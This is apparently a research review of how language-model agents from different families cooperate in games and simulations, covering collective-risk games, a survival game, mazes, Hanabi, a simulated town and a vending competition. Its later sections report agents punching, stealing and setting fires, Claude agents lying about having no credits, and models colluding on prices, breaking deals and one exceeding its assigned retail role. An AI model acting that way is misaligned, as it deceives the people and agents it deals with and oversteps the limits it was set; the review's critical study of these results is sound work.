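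Agents' ignorance of what their partners needed was only part of the trouble. Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 Mini and Qwen each other's projects at the start, which raised their joint efficiency from 79.6% to 85.3% across all three ratios. But a language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 14.8% of rounds without this information and 13.8% with it. Communication clearly mattered, because same-model pairs averaged 18.0% at a ratio of 0.5 when they couldn't exchange messages. Yao and colleagues did not test mixed pairs under that condition, so we can't tell whether diversity would help agents that can't exchange messages.

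### Do models respond to the stakes?

A model can cooperate by habit, whether or not cooperation is worth anything. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

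If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. So a group maximizes its expected payoff by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 units when p is above 0.5.

The basic prompt told agents that the group "must" reach the target, but not what each player should want. A second version used neutral language, and a third added to this that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Each model first played with five copies of itself. These are the average contributions per agent:

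| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When there is no risk, contributing costs the player money and protects nobody, yet four of the five models contributed under the basic prompt. They also contributed under the neutral wording, so stating the goal, not the neutral wording, changed their behaviour. Without a stated goal, these models may have understood the task as reaching the target or paying a fair share.

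Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Claude and Gemini contributed the same at 10% risk as at 90%, which could be sensible for an extremely cautious player. But when Huynh and colleagues used separate calls under the basic prompt to ask these three models whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more on average, they mostly answered correctly for the level of risk, yet their contributions in games with that prompt hardly changed with risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

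Reaching the target is also a poor measure of how well a group plays. Under the basic prompt, Gemini and Grok groups reached it in every game, but Gemini agents had an expected payoff of 20 units and Grok agents only 5, because Grok agents kept contributing after the target had been met. Qwen groups reached it in 2% of games. Their agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When Huynh and colleagues removed two hints about splitting the cost equally, Qwen agents contributed 34.7 units on average instead of 18.4, so they reached the target but overpaid.

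### How the models respond to partners

Huynh and colleagues next placed one agent among five scripted partners. The agent should contribute nothing if the partners never contribute, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always contribute 4 units, because they reach it without help. The agents played only 186 of 1,000 scripted games perfectly, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the fair share.

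An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute at first. After the outcome was settled, Claude, Gemini and GPT almost entirely stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok each contributed between 8 and 16 more units per game. Arithmetic errors could explain some of these late contributions, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

In the mixed groups, a single agent could decide the outcome. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. If the Qwen agent skips the last round and the others contribute exactly their fair share, the pool ends at 118, short of the target. The Gemini groups had no margin for error, but this was not visible in self-play because they always reached the target.

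Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than they needed to, so they could still succeed with one Qwen agent in the group. One Grok agent among five Qwen agents also kept the group from failing in most games, at its own expense. Other models took advantage of Grok's high contributions by contributing less themselves. With five Grok partners, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half its usual amount.

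### Which model spreads

Like Willis and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues simulated a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. They treated each model as one strategy, with payoffs taken from these games. Occasionally an agent with a new model appears, and that model either takes over the population or dies out before the next one arrives. The simulation measures the share of time that each model spends as the only one in the population.

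With six agents, the whole population plays in one group. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and risk, so whoever contributes least earns most, even if they cause the group to fail, unless catastrophe is then certain and everyone is left with nothing. Selection therefore favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% when a model was chosen at random.

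With 30 agents, still playing in groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A Qwen agent's own group always includes at least one Qwen agent, so Qwen agents are in failing groups more often than Gemini agents are. In a larger population, this can outweigh what a Qwen agent saves by skipping the last round. Selection switched to favouring Gemini at a population of just seven or eight. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes.

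This does not contradict Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups did worse. Willis and colleagues increased the number of players in each game, while Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and increased the surrounding population.

The winners changed when Huynh and colleagues weakened the tendency to copy success or removed a candidate model, so these results don't show that any one model is generally better. The mixed groups and the simulations used only the basic prompt. Stating the goal changed how several models played with their own copies, so it might well change which model spreads.

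### Conflict in ordinary language

All these games state their payoffs in numbers. The closest evaluation with scenarios in ordinary language is the Concordia contest, described by Smith and colleagues. In its scenarios, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play games such as the Stag Hunt. A program called the game master determines the outcome of each action an agent attempts.

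Each agent played both as a "resident", in a group of mostly its own copies, and as a "visitor", in a group of mostly unfamiliar agents. Contestants designed their agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Requirements to persuade, negotiate and follow conventions each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

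Contestants could give their agents memory, calculations or logical rules, but every agent had to run on Gemma 2 9B. When a visitor failed to cooperate with its hosts, the cause might have been its software, its partners' strategies or the limits of that small model, which Smith and colleagues blame for some agents losing track of their goals. A difference between model families could not have been the cause. The organisers could use the resident and visitor format to measure differences between families by running the same agent software on several models.

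## Do mixed teams do worse on long tasks with a shared goal?

The simplest way to measure the effect of mixing models is to give every agent the same goal and software, score them as a team, and change only the models. Three studies from 2026 do this with a survival game, a maze and the card game Hanabi. Mixed teams coordinated worse in the survival game. In the maze, the result depended on which models were paired and which spoke first. In Hanabi, the one mixture tested scored between the two models it combined. Whether a mixed team counts as worse also depends on what it is compared with.

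### Three possible baselines

Suppose that three models differ only in reliability. An agent on model A does its part of any task 90% of the time, an agent on B 60% and an agent on C 30%. They succeed or fail independently and understand each other perfectly. Some tasks need all three agents, such as lifting a heavy beam, while any one of them can do others, such as finding a key. These are the chances of success (the example is invented):

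| Team | Task that needs all three | Task that needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | 73% | 99.9% |
| Three B | 22% | 94% |
| Three C | 3% | 66% |
| Average of the three teams above | 32% | 86% |
| One of each | 16% | 97% |

On the beam task, the mixed team does half as well as the average single-model team, but six times as well as three copies of C. A developer who could have used A for every agent loses 57 percentage points by mixing. If one agent has to run on C, the mixed team is still better than using C for all three.

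The cross-play gap is defined relative to the average score of the unmixed teams, but that baseline can mislead here. Mixing lowered the score on the beam and raised it on the key, even though no agent misunderstood anything. This happens whenever the agents differ in reliability. If their success rates are a, b and c, the mixed team lifts the beam with probability abc, which is less than the average of a³, b³ and c³ unless the three rates are equal. The team fails to find the key only if all three agents fail, so by the same inequality, applied to failure rates, the mixed team fails less often than the unmixed teams do on average.

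However, abc can't be smaller than the cube of the lowest rate, so on these assumptions a mixed team never does worse than three copies of its weakest member. A score below that level is much better evidence that the models are interfering with each other.

### A survival game for three agents

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a game based on the survival game Craftax. Three agents gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. Each agent's prompt has instructions to coordinate with its teammates and to "maximize the number of achievements while staying alive". It lists some achievements that an agent can earn alone and others that need teamwork, but gives no rule for choosing between them.

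Each agent has a role. The warrior makes swords and arrows and does double damage in close combat. The forager collects water and saplings, eats animals, and can go longer without food or drink. The miner makes pickaxes and torches and places stone. Agents can attempt the special actions of other roles, but at the hardest setting they succeed only 10% of the time.

Some trees, rocks, monsters and building sites need two or three agents to act on them in the same turn, each from a different side. Others need a handover, in which one agent starts a job and another finishes it within a few turns. The game places these tasks differently in every episode, so agents can't memorise them. Each agent sees only its surroundings, but it can send a message and write private notes every turn.

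An episode can last 10,000 turns but ends early if all the agents die. At the hardest setting, teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro lasted about 1,100 turns on average and teams of Gemma 4 31B about 400 (calculated from the number of logged turns).

Tessera and colleagues score coordination tasks, worth up to 159 points, separately from base tasks, worth up to 217, and report each score as a percentage of its maximum. An achievement counts once for the team if any agent earns it. Teams whose agents all used the same model scored low on both kinds of task. Across 13 models, the average total was 6.2% at the hardest setting, while three of the researchers scored 22.1% in a single session as a team.

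Models with high base scores don't always score high on coordination. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score at the hardest setting (11.8%) but scored only 4.2% on coordination, less than half the score of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B (9.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro led on both, with 13.8% on base tasks and 17.5% on coordination.

Tessera and colleagues then tested six mixed teams at the hardest setting. One combined three sizes of Gemma 4 and played 20 episodes, each with a different random seed. The others combined models from different families and played ten episodes each. All six scored below the average of their members' single-model teams on coordination, by 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points and 3.3 on average. The table adds the other two baselines (the mixed teams' scores are mostly reconstructed from the published differences):

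| Warrior, forager, miner | Weakest member | Average | Strongest member | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 7.2% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 4.2% | 9.6% | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B | 4.2% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
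| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 8.6% |

Every mixed team also scored below its strongest member's single-model team. Against the weakest member, though, three teams did better and three did worse.

On base tasks, five of the six teams beat the average, and the mean gain was 1.1 points, but no team beat its strongest member. One agent can earn most base achievements for the team, while coordination achievements need several agents, so the results fit the same pattern as the invented example. At least part of the 3.3-point drop on coordination could therefore occur even if the models understood each other as well as copies of the same model do.

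The teams that scored below their weakest member are harder to explain this way, but two of the three shortfalls are tiny. The team of GPT-5.4, Gemma and Qwen scored 3.7%, while GPT-5.4, its weakest member, scored 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 6.6%. Only the team of two Gemmas with Gemini as warrior was clearly below its weakest member, at 5.0% against 8.8%. When Tessera and colleagues made Gemini the miner instead, the same three models scored 8.6%, about level with the weakest member.

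The average also depends on which model had which role. Gemini was the warrior in three of its four teams, and a different arrangement might have reduced the losses. The miner makes the pickaxes that the team needs before it can collect stone, coal or iron, so that role may suit the strongest model better. But all three models changed roles at once, and each version played only ten episodes, so this comparison can't show which change mattered.

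If mixing made no difference and the six results were independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six falling below the average. They aren't independent, because Gemma 4 31B was in five of the teams and Gemini in four, and the same single-model scores serve as the baseline each time. One unusually good set of Gemini runs could make four mixed teams look bad. But even if Gemini's true coordination score were 13.5%, the bottom of its confidence interval, its four teams would still be between 0.9 and 5.6 points below average, by this report's calculation. The published results don't include confidence intervals for the mixed teams.

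The overall loss was also small, at about three points out of a possible 376, combining a loss of 3.3 points on coordination with a gain of 1.1 on base tasks. Five of the six teams finished within 0.8 percentage points of the average combined score. The sixth, with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemmas, finished 3 points below the average.

Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may need to align their ways of communicating, how far ahead they plan, or their actions. They didn't test this, but their logs show that single-model teams differed in how they planned and communicated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's private notes contained an ordered plan 69% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemma 4 31B, and 36% of its messages dealt with timing, compared with 22%. In one note, Gemini planned to give a teammate wood on the turn after the teammate was due to ask for it, a plan that fails if the teammate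 doesn't work to a timetable.

Three Gemini agents that couldn't send messages scored 5.3% on coordination, about the same as a mixed team that could, with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemmas. A strong model may therefore gain little from being able to talk to weaker partners. The mixed team's messages could still have been useful, since Gemma 4 31B also needs messages to coordinate and dropped from 8.8% to 3.8% without them.

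### Mazes with half a map each

In ALEM, a low coordination score could mean that an agent couldn't find the right rock or died before reaching it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task to separate solo skill from the ability to work together. Two agents must find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each has a text map with about half the cells hidden, and together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before they make it, and they have up to 50 turns to talk in any format they like.

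Davidson and colleagues first gave each of 32 models a complete map to solve alone. They next gave one agent both half-maps to test whether it could combine the information, and then split the half-maps between two copies of the model. A model that does well with both half-maps but badly with a copy of itself can solve the maze and combine the information, so its difficulty is with collaborating.

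Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes on its own, but two copies scored only 0.39, compared with 0.88 for two copies of o3. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the agents complete. If the shortest route takes eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. A separate model extracts the agreed moves from the conversation, and software checks them under many coordinate systems so that the agents aren't penalised for describing a correct route in an unusual way.

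The results for mixed pairs varied widely. In this table, the stronger model is the one that scored higher with its own copy:

| Stronger and weaker model | Two of the stronger | Two of the weaker | Mixed, stronger starts | Mixed, weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
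| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Davidson and colleagues published results for 13 pairs in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, 11 pairs beat their weaker member, but only two beat their stronger member. Eight beat the average of their two members, four fell below it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 was either level with it or 0.06 below (this report's arithmetic). So most mixed pairs in the maze had no cross-play gap, whereas every team in ALEM had one on coordination.

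Pairing models from different developers did not in itself lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.77 together, well above the 0.62 they averaged when each was paired with its own copy. Yet GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse together than either did with a copy, although the differences are small compared with the margins of error. The researchers also see signs that models work better within their own family. Flash-Lite improved a lot when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash and not at all with GPT-4.1. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also does better with its own copy than GPT-4.1 does with its own, so family isn't the only possible reason.

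In ten of the 13 pairs, the score was higher when the stronger model started. The difference was sometimes large, such as 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When o3 started, it and GPT-4.1-mini scored well above their average of 0.64, but they fell just short of it when GPT-4.1-mini started.

The opening messages suggest why. In effect, o3 treats the task as building a shared map, while GPT-4.1-mini treats it as agreeing on the next step. When o3 starts, it numbers the rows and columns, says which corner the numbering starts from, lists everything on its map and asks for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini starts, it suggests moving right and asks whether its partner agrees. The rules allow both approaches, because they require agreement on every move but don't specify whether to plan the route first.

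The model that goes second tends to copy the one that goes first. After GPT-4.1-mini opened with a single move, o3 proposed coordinates but no longer tried to put the whole map together. When o3 goes first, GPT-4.1-mini adopts the conventions o3 sets out.

Davidson and colleagues tested this by replacing a model partway through. When o3 wrote only the first message and a second GPT-4.1-mini then replaced it, the pair did substantially better than two GPT-4.1-minis that started without o3. o3 had seen only its half of the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have revealed the route. Bringing in o3 after two weaker agents had talked for several turns helped less.

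Two copies of the same model don't always share a convention either. In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first wrote positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch went unnoticed at first. The agents ended up treating an open cell as a wall.

Mixed pairs did disagree more, though. Davidson and colleagues labelled the disagreements in a large sample of conversations and found that, after allowing for differences in the models' strength, the odds of any disagreement in same-model pairs were 0.60 times those in mixed pairs. When disagreements did arise, they were about as likely in both kinds of pair to be over strategy or the meaning of terms rather than facts. Disagreement can stop a mistake, so more of it isn't necessarily worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash once claimed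 that a cell was a wall, Grok 3 Mini pointed out that Gemini's own map showed a path, and Gemini corrected itself.

### One stronger player in Hanabi

Hanabi allows a more direct comparison with the reinforcement-learning programs whose scores collapsed when they played with partners from other training runs. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar collapse in language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models in games with two to five players, but only one combination of different models.

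Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Each mixed team had one Grok 3 Mini and between one and four o4-minis, and teams of each size played ten games. The mixed teams' average fell between these two averages. When Grok 3 Mini had only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

A mixed team scoring between its two models is a weak result, and whether it counts as a success again depends on the baseline. The simple average of the two models' scores is 13.1. But Grok 3 Mini filled only one seat in each team, so an average weighted by seats would be about 12.5 across the four team sizes, assuming each model scores the same at every size. A mixed score of 12.8 would be below the simple average but above the weighted one. In five-player games, the weighted baseline is only 0.7 points above o4-mini's own score,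 so a rise of 1.7 points over that score would mean that Grok 3 Mini contributed more than its share.

The pairing is also a poor test of clashing conventions. The reinforcement-learning programs were equally good players with incompatible codes, whereas Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini differ in a more basic skill, keeping notes on what every player knows about their cards. Agents had to do this themselves in this version of the game, and o4-mini was bad at it. When the game software supplied these deductions, o4-mini's average score was about 3.7 points higher and Grok 3 Mini's only about 2.1. Adding one player that keeps better notes would probably help a team of o4-minis even if the two models disagreed about some hints.

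Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that they tested only two models in one setting. Yet elsewhere in the paper they claim that cross-play "scales smoothly with model capability" and that adding stronger players one after another helps. One pairing can't show how the score changes across models, and no mixed team had more than one Grok 3 Mini, so the results can't show the effect of adding more than one stronger player. Both models date from 2025, and newer models may follow different conventions, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did in the smaller version of Hanabi.

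A better test would pair models that play differently but score about the same when teamed with their own copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini may be such a pair. In Ramesh and colleagues' results, their scores differed by about 0.2 points in five-player games when they were given the software's deductions. All the agents had the same instructions, but Gemini played aggressively until the team had lost two of its three lives and then became careful, while Grok 3 Mini avoided losing lives throughout.

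## What happened when model families shared a simulated town?

The agents in Emergence World, a simulated town, had only a broad instruction about how to live, whereas the mixed teams in ALEM and Hanabi had a score to maximise. Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*), ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in every town.

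Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe the experiment in detail, and Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a shorter web report, has the crime totals:

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

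### The goal and the rules

The prompt ended by telling each agent that its "ultimate goal is to live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". It told the agent to do what it believed was best for itself, the community, the city and the universe, without ranking them. Each agent also had a role with its own aim. For example, the conflict mediator was to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontations, and the resource strategist was to make sure agents lost out if they did nothing.

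Agents also had to stay alive. Their energy kept falling, and they died if it reached zero. To recharge, they had to be at home and spend credits, which they earned mainly by persuading other agents to vote to give them a grant. Agents could also vote to remove an agent.

Agents could read the rules as prohibitions or as drawbacks to weigh. The prompt listed punching as one way to gain influence, which every agent needed, but added that physical violence was criminal. It described theft as illegal, risky and "not recommended". The arson tool's description told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

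Published excerpts suggest that the models interpreted the same roles differently. On the first day in the Claude town, the resource strategist, Flora, proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the conflict mediator, Anchor, proposed that all public research claims be testable. In the Grok town, Anchor got into a fight within hours. Another agent punched Anchor first, but Anchor promised to "punch the complacency out", apparently echoing its role description, which calls complacency the enemy. Flora threatened Anchor with a remark about tax evaders and then stole its credits. However, Akkil and colleagues chose these excerpts as illustrations.

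### What counted as a crime

Emergence World counted a crime whenever an agent punched someone, stole credits or set fire to a building. Failed attempts, threats and lies didn't count, and a punch counted as much as a fire. The totals also depend on how long the agents lived. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day (this report's calculation), but the Gemini town's total was much higher because its agents survived longer.

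Agents in the Claude town still behaved badly in some ways, despite the town's zero. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception and then checked the flags against the town's records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases of an agent begging for credits and claiming to have none when it still had some, more than in any other town. The paper is inconsistent about whether deception was against the rules, listing it among the prohibited acts in one place and among acts that break no explicit rule in another.

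The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain. Emergence AI reports 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference. The breakdown also seems to include at least one threat, and it lists 28 fires by Flora, while another passage gives 56.

If each agent had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town, the mixed town would have had about 260 crimes, by this report's own calculation. Mixing therefore increased crime by the company's count but slightly reduced it by the paper's.

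### Who survived and who offended

The same calculation for survival predicts five survivors, the two Claude agents and the three Gemini agents, but only three agents survived. Both Claude agents were apparently among them, because they wrote a welcome letter to a planned newcomer when three residents were left. If so, at least two of the Gemini agents died, although all ten survived in the Gemini-only town. This is the clearest sign that mixing the models affected the outcome, but it comes from a single run.

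Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown. Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that the offenders died. Two of the three survivors were Claude agents, so at least one of Flora and Mira must have died by the end.

The Grok agents committed offences in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but the agents' roles may also have contributed. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The Grok town also had a conflict mediator and a resource strategist, both of whom were in trouble on the first day. A fairer test would compare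 the same three roles in both towns, or rotate the models among the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did in their social network.

Role doesn't fully explain the differences between agents either. The third Gemini agent in the mixed town, the conflict mediator, had the instructions that most openly encouraged confrontation, but it offended in only 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora and 3.1% for Mira.

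### A Claude agent retaliates

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence is a single episode. Kade, a Claude agent assigned the role of risk researcher, committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day ten, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions there, and the other Claude agent committed none. Threats don't count as crimes, so Claude's official total for the mixed town should be two.

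Kade may have learned a new norm, or it may have interpreted the rules the same way all along. Suppose an agent thinks the ban on theft has an exception for someone who keeps burning down its home. It would never steal in a town without an arsonist, so in the Claude town it would look exactly like an agent that considers the ban absolute.

Two experiments could help separate these explanations. One would put a scripted arsonist in a town of Claude agents. If they retaliated there too, exposure to other models' norms would not be necessary for retaliation. The other would move Kade, with its memories intact, to a peaceful town. If it continued to steal, that would suggest a learned habit. Akkil and colleagues say the platform can simulate an agent going rogue, but they don't report either experiment.

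Early differences between the towns are better evidence of how each model interprets the rules than later ones, because the agents have had less time to influence one another. On the first date in the logs, when the agents had been in contact for less than a day, the automatic classifier flagged 51 actions in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town, five in the mixed town and none in the other two. These raw flags are noisy and include failed attempts and suspected lies.

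### How much one run can show

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and says the general pattern was consistent, but it published figures from only one representative run per town. The ten agents in a town constantly react to one another, and one early punch can start a chain of revenge, so even hundreds of crimes amount to only one observation of how a town turns out. Akkil and colleagues report that small differences on the first day grew over time and that the outcome was more or less fixed within a week. We would need to see the other runs to know how often a mixed town ends with three survivors rather than, say, seven.

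The study is also a poor guide to each developer's best models. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because of the cost of running ten agents for 15 days, and they used Grok without its reasoning mode. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive, which looks more like incompetence than an unusual idea of fulfilment.

Emergence AI concludes that autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards proven to work as specified. But it didn't compare towns with and without such safeguards, and it may have a commercial interest in that conclusion because it builds AI for businesses. It says it isn't making causal claims about the models. The sharp contrast between the single-model towns is reasonable evidence that the models act differently under the same prompt, provided the unpublished runs were similar. The evidence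 about mixing is much weaker, since there was only one mixture and one assignment of models to roles.

### Seven models in 208 discussions

Unlike Emergence World, *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) includes repeated runs, though its interactions are much simpler. Groups of agents discussed a project brief, usually for a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. The system prompt gave each agent only a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and the names of the others. The study ran 208 discussions under 12 conditions, with 21 in each of the main conditions.

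Each mixed group had seven working models from four developers: three Llama models, two gpt-oss models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. The eighth member was a discontinued DeepSeek model that produced only error messages. El Kandoussi included it to see how the others would respond. Each single-model group had eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

Two other language models labelled every message for five behaviours: sending a short message without content, commenting on the conversation, assigning a task to another agent, naming at least two specific technologies, and agreeing with an agent by name. A label counted only if both judges applied it. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' behavioural profiles using cosine similarity. If x and y are two agents' rates for the five behaviours, the similarity is:

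Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

Because rates can't be negative, the result lies between 0, when two agents share no behaviours, and 1, when they show the behaviours in the same proportions. In an invented example, if one agent assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and names technologies in 20%, and another does the reverse, their similarity is 0.8. The measure ignores overall frequency, so two agents would still score 1 if one did everything half as often as the other.

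| Condition | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Mixed group, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Mixed group, real model names | 0.77 |
| Mixed group, no system prompt | 0.89 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows, 0.48 to 0.65 and 0.80 to 0.89, don't overlap, so a few unusual conversations are unlikely to explain the difference. Part of it could come from using Llama for the single-model groups, because copies of another model might have varied more. Only the mixed groups had a broken member to talk about, which could also have contributed.

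When the agents could see real model names, they named technologies more often, assigned fewer tasks and agreed with one another less. El Kandoussi can't tell which part of a name caused this, since a label like "GPT-OSS 120B" reveals both brand and size. Labels can also affect what a group decides, not just how its members talk. In Emergence World, the prompt told each agent which model it ran on, which may have influenced the agents there too.

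El Kandoussi argues that the differences emerge from interaction, because agents showed at least one of the five behaviours in 64.3% of messages in groups but only 4.2% when working alone. Part of that drop is automatic, since an agent without partners can't assign them tasks or agree with them by name. The fall in messages naming technologies, from 39% in groups to 4% alone, is more informative because an agent doesn't need a partner to name a technology.

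None of this shows that the models disagreed about the goal. One agent may list software while another hands out tasks because they interpret the brief differently, or because they have different habits. El Kandoussi didn't measure the quality of the plans, so greater variety in a mixed group wasn't necessarily an advantage.

### Longer-running mixtures

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives agents from several developers a shared goal and lets them work on the real internet. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer and joins a group chat, and the organisers set a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. The Village went through 16 goals in nine months and has hosted 19 models. It later grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day, with goals as broad as reducing global poverty, as described in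 Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village is a useful source of examples of agents handling a vague goal together, but its goals and models keep changing, so it is hard to separate the effect of mixing models from everything else.

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, puts models in direct competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Claude broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

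Claude also tried to become a wholesaler, which went beyond its assigned retail business. It may have understood the task more broadly than the other models did, or it may have pursued the same aim more resourcefully. The number of broken agreements is hard to interpret without knowing how many each model made. Breaking a price-fixing agreement can also benefit customers, so the model that broke the most promises to its rivals didn't necessarily do the most harm.

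## Is it the interpretation that differs, or something else?

Most of the differences between models described so far, like Claude's venture into wholesaling, have more than one possible explanation. The models may interpret the goal differently, but they may also differ in skill, willingness to help or beliefs about their partners. Some apparent differences between model families may also have little to do with family. Several recent studies tested these possibilities by changing one factor while keeping the written goal the same.

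### Help that costs nothing

An agent that refuses to help in a social dilemma may be protecting its own score. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that motive. Ten agents running the same model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, at no cost. A sender kept its own copy of anything it sent, so sharing did not affect its own earnings. The prompt told every agent to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate with the others.

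The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Gathering the pieces takes one round and submitting takes another, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks. Groups of o3 agents averaged 34.4, or 16.9% as many.

This 17% is the share of tasks finished. The o3 agents truthfully answered about 60% of requests, but a task can't be finished while any piece is missing. If a task needed four requests, each with an independent 60% chance of success, all four pieces would arrive 13% of the time (this report's calculation), although agents could ask again.

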